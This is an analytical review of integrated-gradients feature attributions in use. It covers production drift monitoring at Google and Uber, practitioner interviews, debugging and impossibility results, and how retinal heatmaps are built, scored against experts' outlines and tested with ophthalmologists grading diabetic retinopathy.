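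In the reconstructed fault, a coding error in two features had lowered the average prediction by 8.8%. Both features, unimportant before the error, went to the top of the list. The team then added a normalisation step to make the model less sensitive to such errors.

This is better evidence than a single success story, because the engineers knew which features they had corrupted and compared two methods. But when Vishnampet and colleagues tried to use the system for continuous alerts, too many were false, so their results support using attributions to find the cause of a known problem more than using them as the first warning, as in Google's case. The results also may not apply to integrated gradients, which can give different numbers. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), removing either feature lowers the output by 6, while integrated gradients gives each feature 3.

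### Uber's system

Uber reported in October 2025 that it had built integrated gradients into Michelangelo, the platform its teams use to train and run models for tasks such as pricing, estimating arrival times and detecting fraud. It chose the method partly for its completeness and partly because it works with both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two frameworks its teams use. Teams turn it on in the configuration files that control training and evaluation, or run it in a notebook to investigate a single prediction.

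Many of Uber's features are categories, such as payment method. Integrated gradients needs a path from the baseline to the input, but there is no point halfway between cash and a credit card. A neural network avoids this problem by converting each category into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Uber's software computes attributions for the numbers in the embedding and combines them into one score for the category. If an embedding had three numbers with attributions of 0.10, −0.04 and 0.02, adding them would give the payment method a score of 0.08. Adding also preserves completeness. When a category did not appear in training, the software skips the input or substitutes a safe default.

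Users can choose a baseline of zeros, the mean, the median or their own values, and they must specify which layer of the network contains the embeddings. Uber's usual formats for packaging finished models do not provide gradients, so the team had to start saving the original models as well. To speed up large jobs, it spread the calculations over many processors with Ray, an open-source tool. This cut running time by over 80% in some cases, though the number of gradients to compute stayed the same.

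Uber also compared integrated gradients with SHAP, LIME and the importance scores of XGBoost, a tool for building decision-tree models. Its engineers altered the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much worse the model performed. Uber reports that altering the features chosen by integrated gradients consistently harmed performance the most, in both regression and classification tasks, but it published no figures. The test would have favoured integrated gradients if the engineers replaced the features with the same baseline that method had used. Even a fair test would show only that a method finds features that matter to the model, not that it helps engineers fix problems.

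The best evidence of a practical benefit is Uber's account of a fault that one team found. A feature that had been irrelevant in training became dominant in production because the data had shifted. Integrated gradients exposed the change quickly, and the team fixed the data pipeline. Uber does not say how long the fault had lasted, what it had cost or whether other checks had missed it.

In another case, high attributions showed that new data on users' behaviour strongly influenced the top results of a large ranking model. Uber took this as confirmation that the data were valuable, but the model could have used them without ranking any better. To find out whether the data improved the ranking, the team would have to train a model without them and compare the results.

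The system runs offline, in batches or notebooks, because integrated gradients is too slow for Uber's live predictions. Choosing the baseline and the layer takes detailed knowledge of the model, and Uber acknowledges that the system is hard for new users to learn.

### Who uses attributions in companies

Interviews from before Google released its drift monitor suggest that engineers were already the main users of attributions. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used or studied such tools. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values. Engineers mostly used attributions to debug models and to check before release that a model relied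 on sensible features. Organisations rarely showed attributions to the people affected by a decision.

One organisation used integrated gradients to show content moderators which word contributed most to a review being flagged as malicious. Another used related heatmaps to check models that detect drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers found that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. They could review the heatmaps for one video but had no useful way to combine them over 100 million frames. Attributions for tables are easier to combine because a column such as income means the same thing in every row, whereas a pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next.

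The data scientists who had no explanation tools wanted something close to Google's later product. Several worried about drift after deployment. One organisation could already measure how much each feature had drifted, but wanted to know which of the drifting features were important to the model.

These interviews are good evidence of what engineers wanted and did, but they did not measure whether attributions saved time or prevented failures. They are also not fully independent of the method's developers. Ankur Taly, who helped invent integrated gradients and later co-wrote Google's account of the 2019 case, was one of the authors. Fiddler Labs, his employer at the time and a start-up that sells explanation and monitoring tools, led the interviews with the data scientists who had none. More recent interviews suggest that widely used methods do not always satisfy their users. *Adoption of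 Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that only 4 of 15 experts said their explanation methods, most often SHAP or LIME, met their goals.

### Whether people can spot a defective model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put known faults into image classifiers to test whether attributions revealed them. For one fault, they trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of sky or bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. Integrated gradients and most of the other methods correctly put much of their attribution on the background.

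Other faults were harder to see. When the researchers gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label, the attributions for those images looked much the same as with the right labels. They also ran pictures of clothes through a network trained on handwritten digits. The integrated-gradients maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothes, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were essentially unrelated. An engineer comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed that they came from the wrong network.

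The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Each participant saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell. The table gives the average ratings for a normal model and for one that had learned to recognise breeds by the backgrounds of the photographs. SmoothGrad here averages plain gradients.

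| Attribution method | Normal model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With integrated gradients, participants rated the defective model slightly higher than the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues reported no statistical test of that difference, which may be due to chance, but the ratings don't suggest that the maps helped people recognise the defect. The other two methods did much better. Participants firmly rejected models with random labels or a scrambled final layer, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds was a more important test of the maps, because it was shown dogs on the backgrounds it had learned, so its predictions revealed little about the defect.

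The experiment differs from production work in ways that could make attributions look more or less useful than they are to engineers. Participants had not built the models and saw only a few images at a time, so an engineer who knew the data might have done better. On the other hand, most people can check a prediction about a dog more easily than one about fraud, and the researchers acknowledge that people might rely more on attributions in an unfamiliar task. The study also used images, whereas Google's monitor and Uber's examples use named features, which are easier to interpret.

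*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible irrelevant signal if the practitioner already suspects it, but that the methods tested could not reliably reveal an unsuspected one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure this and argues that some methods may detect unknown signals after all. The disagreement matters for debugging because engineers who already suspect a feature can test it directly.

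### What attributions do not reveal about a model

Engineers may also want to know how a prediction would change if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reliably show this. The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. For classes of models broad enough to include ordinary neural networks, no rule based on such attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing about a model's behaviour near an input.

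Integrated gradients can give an input the same attribution whether a small increase in it would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. One model's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Another's rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the whole distance. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, because both outputs end up 1 above their baseline value. But at x = 2, the plain gradient is negative for the first model and positive for the second, because a small increase in x lowers the first output and raises the second.

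The theorem implies that a rejected loan applicant cannot conclude from a positive attribution that a higher value of that feature would help. An engineer also cannot conclude from an attribution of zero that a model ignores a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem matters less for drift monitoring, where engineers check whether a feature's contribution relative to a baseline has changed, unless they also conclude that raising the feature would raise the score.

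Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for most real models. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing a feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

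These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that attributions highlighted the sky behind the birds. Adebayo and colleagues examined large regions in a model they had deliberately trained to use backgrounds, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested individual pixels in ordinary models. An attribution map can correctly highlight a broad area without predicting the effect of changing a single pixel there.

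Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example, an engineer wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can move a model's output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output can move this much, with no false alarms. This takes far more computation than the 50 gradients of a typical attribution, but it tests directly for the effect the engineer cares about.

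## Turning pixel scores into a marked image, and whether the marks fall on lesions

Clinicians who grade retinal photographs need to see attributions as a picture, usually an overlay on the photograph itself. Making an overlay involves several choices that integrated gradients does not specify, so two overlays made from identical attributions can look quite different. Researchers have compared overlays with lesions that specialists outlined by hand. Integrated gradients matched the outlines better than chance but also marked many areas without lesions, and at least one other method usually did better.

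### From attributions to an overlay

A network that assigns one of five grades produces five probabilities, and the software has to pick one to explain, usually the highest. The probabilities always sum to 1, so a pixel's integrated-gradients attributions for the five grades sum to zero. A red dot that counts towards "moderate" therefore counts against at least one other grade. A healthy eye also gets an overlay, even though it has no lesions to receive the attributions, because completeness applies to the output for "none" too.

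Each pixel of a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, so it gets three attributions. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, add the three together. Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, keep only the largest. Suppose one pixel has attributions of 0.05, −0.04 and 0.01, and another has 0.02 for each colour. Adding the attributions ranks the second pixel higher (0.06 against 0.02), but keeping only the largest ranks the first higher (0.05 against 0.02).

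The software can show negative scores in a second colour, drop them, or remove their minus signs. The choice affects how lesions look. Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores at the rims of spots and negative ones inside, so dropping the negative scores leaves a ring, while removing the minus signs fills in the spot. Ayhan and colleagues removed the signs for integrated gradients. This makes lesions easier to see, but viewers can no longer tell which pixels counted against the diagnosis.

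The software then converts scores to brightness. If it divides every score by the highest one, a single extreme pixel can make everything else nearly invisible. Ayhan and colleagues found that maps scaled this way were too sparse for people to interpret, even when averaged over five networks. They instead capped the highest scores, choosing the cap so that the map's total brightness was a set fraction of a fully lit picture's. Raising that fraction enlarges the marked regions.

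An overlay may also hide scores below a threshold. The table gives invented scores for a patch of retina five squares wide and five high. A microaneurysm lies in the second square of row 2, and the right-hand column lies on the edge of the optic disc.

| Row | Scores | Marked at 0.30 or more | Marked at 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 0.05 0.01 0.00 0.12 | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ ■ |
| 2 | 0.06 0.40 0.22 0.03 0.18 | □ ■ □ □ □ | □ ■ ■ □ ■ |
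| 3 | 0.01 0.20 0.04 0.02 0.15 | □ □ □ □ □ | □ ■ □ □ ■ |
| 4 | 0.03 0.02 0.04 0.01 0.05 | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ |
| 5 | 0.14 0.04 0.02 0.03 0.01 | □ □ □ □ □ | ■ □ □ □ □ |

At a threshold of 0.30, a clinician sees one mark, on the microaneurysm. At 0.10, the clinician sees a larger blob around the microaneurysm, a strip along the disc and a stray spot in the corner. The first image looks more precise, but it shows only 21% of the total attribution, compared with 74% for the second.

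Capping can change the picture just as much. If the software caps these scores at 0.20 before scaling, the square on the disc that scored 0.18 appears at 90% brightness, nearly as bright as the microaneurysm, whose score is more than twice as high. Smoothing replaces each score with the average of its neighbourhood, which removes stray spots but also lowers the scores of small lesions. Averaging over blocks of three by three squares lowers the microaneurysm's score from 0.40 to 0.11, and the stricter threshold would then leave the picture blank.

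Some overlays set the cutoff at a percentile instead of a fixed score. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants to the United States, the XRAI overlays on chest X-rays show only regions that reach the 70th percentile. A percentile rule marks roughly the same share of every image. If every score in the grid were a hundredth as large, as might happen in a healthy eye, the seven highest-scoring squares would still be marked.

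A fixed threshold avoids this but can fail when an eye has many lesions. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 with the first microaneurysm and stays at 1 however many more there are. A single microaneurysm receives an attribution of 1, but ten equal ones receive 0.1 each, because completeness requires the attributions to total 1. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore mark the single microaneurysm but none of the ten.

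Finally, the software colours the marks and blends them with the photograph. In their 2019 study, Google's researchers showed graders green marks over a grey copy of the photograph, and the eye-screening programme in Navarre, Spain, uses circles. Blending reduces contrast, so a mark can make the lesion beneath it harder to see unless the clinician can switch the overlay off. For example, if a microaneurysm is 20 brightness levels darker than the tissue around it, an even layer of colour at 50% opacity reduces the difference to 10 levels.

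### Why fine scores suit small lesions, and why they scatter

Microaneurysms are tiny, and they become even smaller when software shrinks a photograph to the size a network accepts. Ayhan and colleagues reduced photographs 2,848 pixels high to 512, so a dot 20 pixels wide ended up less than 4 pixels wide. Integrated gradients can mark such a dot because it scores every pixel separately.

Grad-CAM, the most common alternative in these comparisons, works at a coarser scale. The late layers of an image network consist of many small grids, each of which records where in the picture a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it affects the chosen grade and adds them up:

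$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

where Aᵏ is the grid for pattern k and wₖ is the average gradient of the grade's score with respect to the cells of that grid. The software then stretches the result, M, to the size of the photograph. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, used a network called MobileNet, whose last grid has 21 by 21 cells for a photograph of 672 by 672 pixels. Each cell covers 1,024 pixels, so Grad-CAM can point to the neighbourhood of a microaneurysm but cannot outline it.

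The pixel scores from integrated gradients tend to scatter, partly because networks detect edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels. Consider a simple edge detector, F = x₁ − x₂, with a black baseline and two equally bright pixels of 0.8. The output is 0 because there is no edge, but the pixels receive attributions of 0.8 and −0.8. These sum to 0, as they should, but if the software drops negative scores, the overlay shows a strong mark on plain tissue. A real network combines thousands of such detectors, and their contributions cancel only partly.

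A black baseline also tends to produce higher scores in bright areas, because they differ from it most. With an average gradient of 0.01, a pixel of brightness 0.9 scores 0.009 and one of brightness 0.2 scores 0.002. The optic disc is usually the brightest part of a retinal photograph, and haemorrhages are among the darkest. This is partly why the disc can score high even if the network is no more sensitive to it than to a haemorrhage.

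### How well overlays match experts' outlines

Papers on medical networks often print a few overlays as evidence that a network relies on the right structures. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* (2026) presents maps from two methods, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++, for representative tissue samples and calls them "convergent, human-auditable evidence". Like the single retinal photograph in the 2017 paper, these examples do not show how often the marks miss the relevant structures.

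Van Craenendonck and colleagues measured how well the marks match lesions in diabetic retinopathy. They used 81 photographs from IDRiD, a public collection from an eye clinic in India, in which specialists had outlined microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and cotton wool spots. They trained three standard networks to grade retinopathy on other photographs and applied ten attribution methods to each network. They laid a grid of 10 by 10 squares over every photograph and compared the 15 squares containing the most lesion with the 15 that had the highest attribution scores. Microaneurysms made up only 1% of the outlined pixels, so they gave each microaneurysm pixel about 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel.

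A map of random scores would find about 15% of the lesion squares. All 30 combinations of network and method did better, finding between 21% and 51%. The best combination, Grad-CAM on a network called VGG16, still missed about half. Integrated gradients was not the best method for any of the three networks or any of the four kinds of lesion.

The comparison somewhat favoured Grad-CAM, because the researchers tried every layer of each network and kept the one that best matched the outlines. They chose the layer using 54 of the photographs, and the score fell only slightly, to 48%, on the other 27. For microaneurysms alone, guided backpropagation did best. It scores single pixels and discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network. This result fits the expectation that pixel-level scores suit tiny lesions.

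Ayhan and colleagues used the same 81 photographs but used their networks for a simpler task, detecting whether the eye had any retinopathy. They compared 14 methods, mainly on two groups of five networks, and ran integrated gradients with 256 steps. They scored each map with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the lesion and the marks, divided by the sum of their areas. If a lesion covers 10 pixels and a map marks 30, of which 5 are on the lesion, the score is 2 × 5 / (10 + 30), or 0.25.

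Integrated gradients ranked third, behind guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad. It scored 0.06 below the top method on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant difference. Nine of the methods ranked below it did not differ significantly from it. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose each method's brightness fraction to give the closest match to the outlines on these same photographs.

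The maps mostly marked small lesions and left out some large haemorrhages almost entirely. This makes sense, since one microaneurysm is enough to show that an eye has retinopathy, and detecting more lesions adds little. On one photograph, the maps for only two of five networks with the same design marked a cotton wool spot. Ayhan and colleagues advise against using such maps to find every lesion, and a grader who treated unmarked areas as healthy could miss disease there.

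Some apparent errors were due to omissions in the outlines. On the same photograph, the maps marked two haemorrhages that the specialists had not outlined. The IDRiD outlines also leave out several signs of severe disease, such as beaded veins and new vessels, so a map that correctly marked a new vessel would score lower in both studies.

Integrated gradients did worse on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Ayhan and colleagues also tested networks that detect leaking fluid, a sign of active macular degeneration, in these scans. On 52 scans, integrated gradients ranked 12th of 14 by overlap with an ophthalmologist's outlines. The maps often marked the edges of large pools of fluid and left the middle empty. The empty middle lowers the Dice score, although a clinician would probably understand that the ring marked the fluid inside it.

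The comparisons above rank methods against each other but do not show how well a second expert would have done. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again. The researchers compared the second group's outlines and the maps from seven methods with the first two radiologists' outlines. They tested integrated gradients on three network designs, averaging over 30 trained networks for each.

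They used two measures. One was the area where the two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover, which gives 5/35, or 0.14, in the earlier example. The other was the hit rate, the share of cases where the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. All seven methods, including integrated gradients, did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate was still 29% below the radiologists' on average.

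Missed diagnoses do not explain the gap, because the researchers counted only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding. Their networks scored an X-ray with a support device higher than one without about 97% of the time. Yet Grad-CAM's highest point was on the device in only 36% of cases, so an accurate network can still produce an inaccurate map. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one image. Diabetic lesions often have all three properties, though X-ray results may not apply to retinal photographs.

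### When any contact counts as a match

Biswas and colleagues compared integrated gradients and Grad-CAM with the criteria human graders use. They trained a network to assign the five grades and tested it on 103 IDRiD photographs, of which it graded 51 correctly. They kept the highest-scoring 3% of pixels in each integrated-gradients map and the highest-scoring 10% in each Grad-CAM map. Other networks, trained to find lesions and landmarks, outlined these structures. The researchers counted a structure as one the grading network had focused on if even one of the kept pixels fell inside its outline.

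By this measure, integrated gradients touched the optic disc in all 103 photographs and the macula in 90, neither of which is a lesion. The researchers also examined the overlays by eye, recorded which structures were highlighted, and got quite different results. The table gives their total counts across all five grades.

| Photographs in which the map marked the structure, of 103 | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
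|---|---|---|
| Optic disc, any contact | 103 | 87 |
| Optic disc, by eye | 72 | 21 |
| Macula, any contact | 90 | 61 |
| Macula, by eye | 56 | 28 |

Counting any contact between marks and a lesion as a hit favors maps with scattered marks. Suppose 3% of a map's pixels were marked at random. The probability that all 25 pixels of a small lesion would be unmarked is 0.97²⁵, or 47%, so the marks would touch the lesion 53% of the time. For a lesion of 100 pixels the figure is 95%, and for the optic disc, which covers thousands of pixels, contact is practically certain. If the marks instead formed a single randomly placed square covering 10% of the picture, they would touch the 25-pixel lesion only about 10% of the time, despite covering more than three times the area.

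The same rule inflates the results for lesions. Marks from integrated gradients touched a supposed haemorrhage in 29 of the 34 photographs of eyes without retinopathy. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the outlining networks mistook normal tissue for lesions. They repeated the comparison on another collection, in which ophthalmologists had outlined the lesions. Among 616 photographs of moderate or worse disease, marks from integrated gradients touched microaneurysms in 532 and marks from Grad-CAM did so in 453. Human outlines remove the false lesions, but scattered marks still have an advantage, so these counts are poor evidence that integrated gradients locates microaneurysms better than Grad-CAM.

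The counts made by eye are more informative, because a person can ignore a stray pixel. In those counts, integrated gradients still highlighted the optic disc more than three times as often as Grad-CAM. It also highlighted microaneurysms in 64 of the 69 photographs with retinopathy, compared with 53 for Grad-CAM. A clinician using integrated gradients overlays would see more of the small lesions marked, but also many more marks on normal anatomy.

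The hit rate that Saporta and colleagues used has the opposite bias. It depends on a single pixel, so one extreme score outside the outline makes the whole map a miss, however well the other marks fit. This likely lowers the hit rate most for scattered maps. Part of the difference between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in these studies comes from how the researchers scored the maps.

### Wrong map or wrong network

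When an overlay marks healthy tissue, it may misrepresent what the network relies on, or the network may actually rely on something other than lesions. Comparing overlays with experts' outlines cannot show which explanation is right, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge for their X-rays. A hospital would need to know, because the first problem calls for a different attribution method and the second for a different network.

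One way to tell them apart is to alter the marked areas and run the network again. Ayhan and colleagues divided each image into patches and replaced them with random noise, starting with the patch with the highest score on the map. If a map reflects what the network uses, the disease score should fall quickly. The table shows where integrated gradients ranked among the 14 methods.

| Test | Retinal photographs | Retinal scans |
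|---|---|---|
| Overlap with experts' outlines | 3rd | 12th |
| Fall in the disease score when noise replaces marked patches | 4th | 1st |

On the scans, integrated gradients was among the worst methods at matching the ophthalmologist's outlines, but it had the best average result at finding what the networks used. Ten other methods were statistically level with it on that second test, and it did significantly better than the outlines themselves. Once noise had covered the most important outlined fluid, covering more patches in the order of the outlines lowered the score no faster than choosing them at random, while following the order from the maps kept lowering it. The maps had also marked the fovea, the centre of the macula, which the ophthalmologist had not outlined. Fluid changes the shape of the fovea, so the networks probably used that shape as another sign of disease. At least some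 of the marks that hurt integrated gradients in the overlap test therefore correctly showed what the networks used.

Networks do not see patches of noise in training, so the noise itself may cause part of the fall in this kind of test. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this on everyday photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels and retraining the network on the altered images. Van Craenendonck and colleagues report that in Hooker's test, most attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

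Another version reveals the image gradually, in the order that the map ranks its pixels, and records how the network's score changes. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, integrated gradients scored 0.711 on chest X-rays, a random order 0.683 and Grad-CAM 0.594, although Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than those from integrated gradients. Revealing pixels from all over the image may let a network recognise the image early, in which case this measure also favours scattered maps. The paper advises caution in using it.

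A mark on a lesion can also mislead. Ayhan and colleagues found that guided backpropagation matched the experts' outlines best, for both photographs and scans. But they note that in earlier work on everyday photographs, its maps barely changed when researchers used it to explain a different object. A method that mostly traces sharp edges would mark sharp-edged microaneurysms whether or not they influenced the grade. A developer who chose a method only by its overlap with lesions could end up with overlays that look right even when the network relies on something else. A 2025 model builds the map into the network, so it needs no separate attribution method.

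Biswas and colleagues noticed small spots in the same place in most of their IDRiD test images, probably from dust or smudges on the camera. Their maps, especially those from integrated gradients, often marked these spots. The researchers suggest that the spots may have confused the network and lowered its accuracy, but they did not test this. A developer could do so by digitally removing a spot and having the network grade the photograph again. If the probabilities barely changed, the mark would be misleading. If they changed substantially, the overlay would have revealed a fault in the network that could not be identified from its accuracy figures.

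## The 2019 study of graders with and without heatmaps

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested whether overlays help graders. Ten ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs without assistance, with a model's predictions, or with both the predictions and an integrated-gradients heatmap. The predictions and heatmap together made them more accurate on patients with diabetic retinopathy (P < 0.001) but less accurate on patients without it (P = 0.006). The predictions seem to have produced most of the gain.

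### The design

The study used 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. The photographs came from EyePACS, a provider of remote eye screening, and 70% showed no retinopathy, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). The article relays an account by Ehsan Rahimy, a retina surgeon and Google consultant who co-wrote the study. The graders were five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow who had recently finished training.

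Every grader read every photograph once, in one of three conditions, for a total of 17,960 readings. If Google divided the photographs evenly, each grader read roughly 600 in each condition. Because nobody saw a photograph twice, graders could not benefit from remembering an earlier reading. But the assisted and unassisted grades for any one photograph came from different graders, so differences in skill even out only over many photographs.

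In the unassisted condition, graders saw only the photograph. In the grades-only condition, they also saw a bar chart of the model's scores for the five severity levels. The grades-plus-heatmap condition added a green heatmap of the regions that had most influenced the prediction. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) reports that graders could switch the assistance on and off. Google designed the two displays to keep physicians from relying on the model too much or too little, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*. No condition showed the heatmap without the scores, so the study can measure the effect of adding a heatmap to the scores but not the effect of a heatmap alone.

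The model was a later version of the one that Gulshan and colleagues had trained. It assigned all five grades, and its developers had tuned it on a small set of photographs with adjudicated grades. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe how well it agreed with an adjudicated standard, using a measure called kappa. The 2019 study used a version of kappa that penalises each error by the square of its size:

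$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where Oᵢⱼ is the number of photographs that the grader put at level i and the reference standard at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the grader had handed out the same grades at random. Calling a healthy eye mild adds 1 to the penalty, while calling it proliferative adds 16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the earlier tests that Sayres and Krause describe, the model scored 0.84, individual ophthalmologists 0.80 to 0.84 and individual retina specialists 0.82 to 0.91. The graders were therefore getting advice from a model about as good as a good general ophthalmologist.

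Three retina specialists adjudicated the photographs to set the reference standard. Sayres and colleagues then measured how often each grader chose exactly the right level, as well as kappa, sensitivity and specificity. Graders rated their confidence in each grade on a five-point scale. The software also recorded how long they took, and they were not told in advance that it would.

Five-step accuracy on diseased eyes is much lower than sensitivity because the grader must choose exactly the right level. A grader who calls a moderate eye severe gets the level wrong, although the patient still receives a referral.

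### Results with and without disease

Both kinds of assistance helped graders find moderate or worse retinopathy. The table gives the averages over graders, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

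Graders missed about one in five of these cases without assistance, one in eight with grades only, and one in nine with grades and the heatmap. Assistance may also have reduced the differences among graders. The interval for sensitivity is 14 points wide without assistance and 5 points wide with grades only. If the intervals mainly reflect differences among graders, the model's scores brought the weaker ones closer to the rest. The interval is wider with the heatmap added, at almost 8 points, perhaps because some graders used the marks better than others.

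Sayres and colleagues say that sensitivity rose without a corresponding drop in specificity, though average specificity fell by 1.1 points from unassisted grading to grades plus heatmap. Even a small fall matters in screening because specificity concerns people without the disease, who are most of those who attend.

The figures for five-step accuracy come from an earlier abstract of *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which Google still displays on its page for the publication. This abstract reports nine graders and 1,804 photographs instead of ten and 1,796. Its results for eyes with retinopathy follow.

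| Who graded | Exactly right, eyes with retinopathy |
|---|---|
| Graders, unassisted | 47.5% ± 5.6 |
| Graders, grades only | 56.9% ± 5.5 |
| Graders, grades plus heatmap | 61.5% ± 5.5 |
| Model alone | 57.5% |

Graders improved with assistance at every level of disease, including severe and proliferative. These figures should be close to those of the final analysis but are not the same, and the published abstract is authoritative where they differ.

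The loss on healthy eyes appears only in the published abstract, and only for grades plus heatmap. For grades only, Sayres and colleagues report that graders became more accurate overall (P < 0.001). Singh and colleagues attribute the loss to model assistance in general, which blurs the difference between grades only and grades plus heatmap, the distinction that matters most for judging heatmaps.

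The P values apparently compare assisted with unassisted grading. A P value of 0.006 means that a difference at least this large would occur about six times in 1,000 if the assistance had no effect. It does not measure the size of the loss in accuracy. Specificity is also a poor measure of that loss, because calling a healthy eye mild is an error in five-step grading but not a false referral. Suppose 700 of 1,000 eyes have no retinopathy and 200 have mild disease. If heatmaps led graders to call 30 more healthy eyes mild and 10 more moderate, accuracy on healthy eyes would fall by 40 in 700, or 5.7 percentage points, but specificity would fall by only 10 in 900, or 1.1 points.

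### What the heatmap added to the grades

Comparing grades plus heatmap with unassisted grading mixes the effect of the heatmap with that of the scores. The effect of the heatmap alone is the difference between the two assisted conditions. Adding the heatmap raised average sensitivity by 1.2 points and lowered average specificity by 0.6 points.

The table converts these differences into numbers of patients by applying the study's averages to a screening programme of 1,000 people, assuming one photograph each and a 10% prevalence of moderate or worse retinopathy. The share in Krause and colleagues' test set was about 12%.

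| Per 1,000 people screened | Cases found, of 100 | Cases missed | False referrals, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4 | 20.6 | 30.6 |
| Grades only | 87.5 | 12.5 | 35.1 |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7 | 11.3 | 40.5 |

Showing graders the scores leads to 8.1 more cases found and 4.5 more false referrals. Adding the heatmap leads to 1.2 more cases found and 5.4 more false referrals. A programme would thus send between four and five people to an ophthalmologist unnecessarily for each extra case found with the heatmap, compared with about one person for every two extra cases found with the scores.

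That may still be a good trade if missing a case is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. It also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. The extra cases found would equal the extra false referrals if a third of patients had moderate or worse disease, which is possible in a specialist clinic but far above the share in Krause and colleagues' test set.

Chance could explain much of the difference. The confidence interval for sensitivity with the heatmap contains the whole interval for grades only, and the intervals for specificity overlap. This overlap does not rule out a real difference, because the same people graded in both conditions and a direct comparison can be more precise. But the averages do not establish that the heatmap helped graders find more cases, and Sayres and colleagues concluded that for most cases it was "only as effective as grades only".

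The heatmap looks better on five-step accuracy. In the earlier abstract, it raised that accuracy by 4.6 points on eyes with retinopathy, from 56.9% to 61.5%. If 300 of 1,000 people have some retinopathy, as in the study, graders would put about 14 more of them at exactly the right level. A loss of just under 2 points among the 700 with healthy eyes would cancel that gain.

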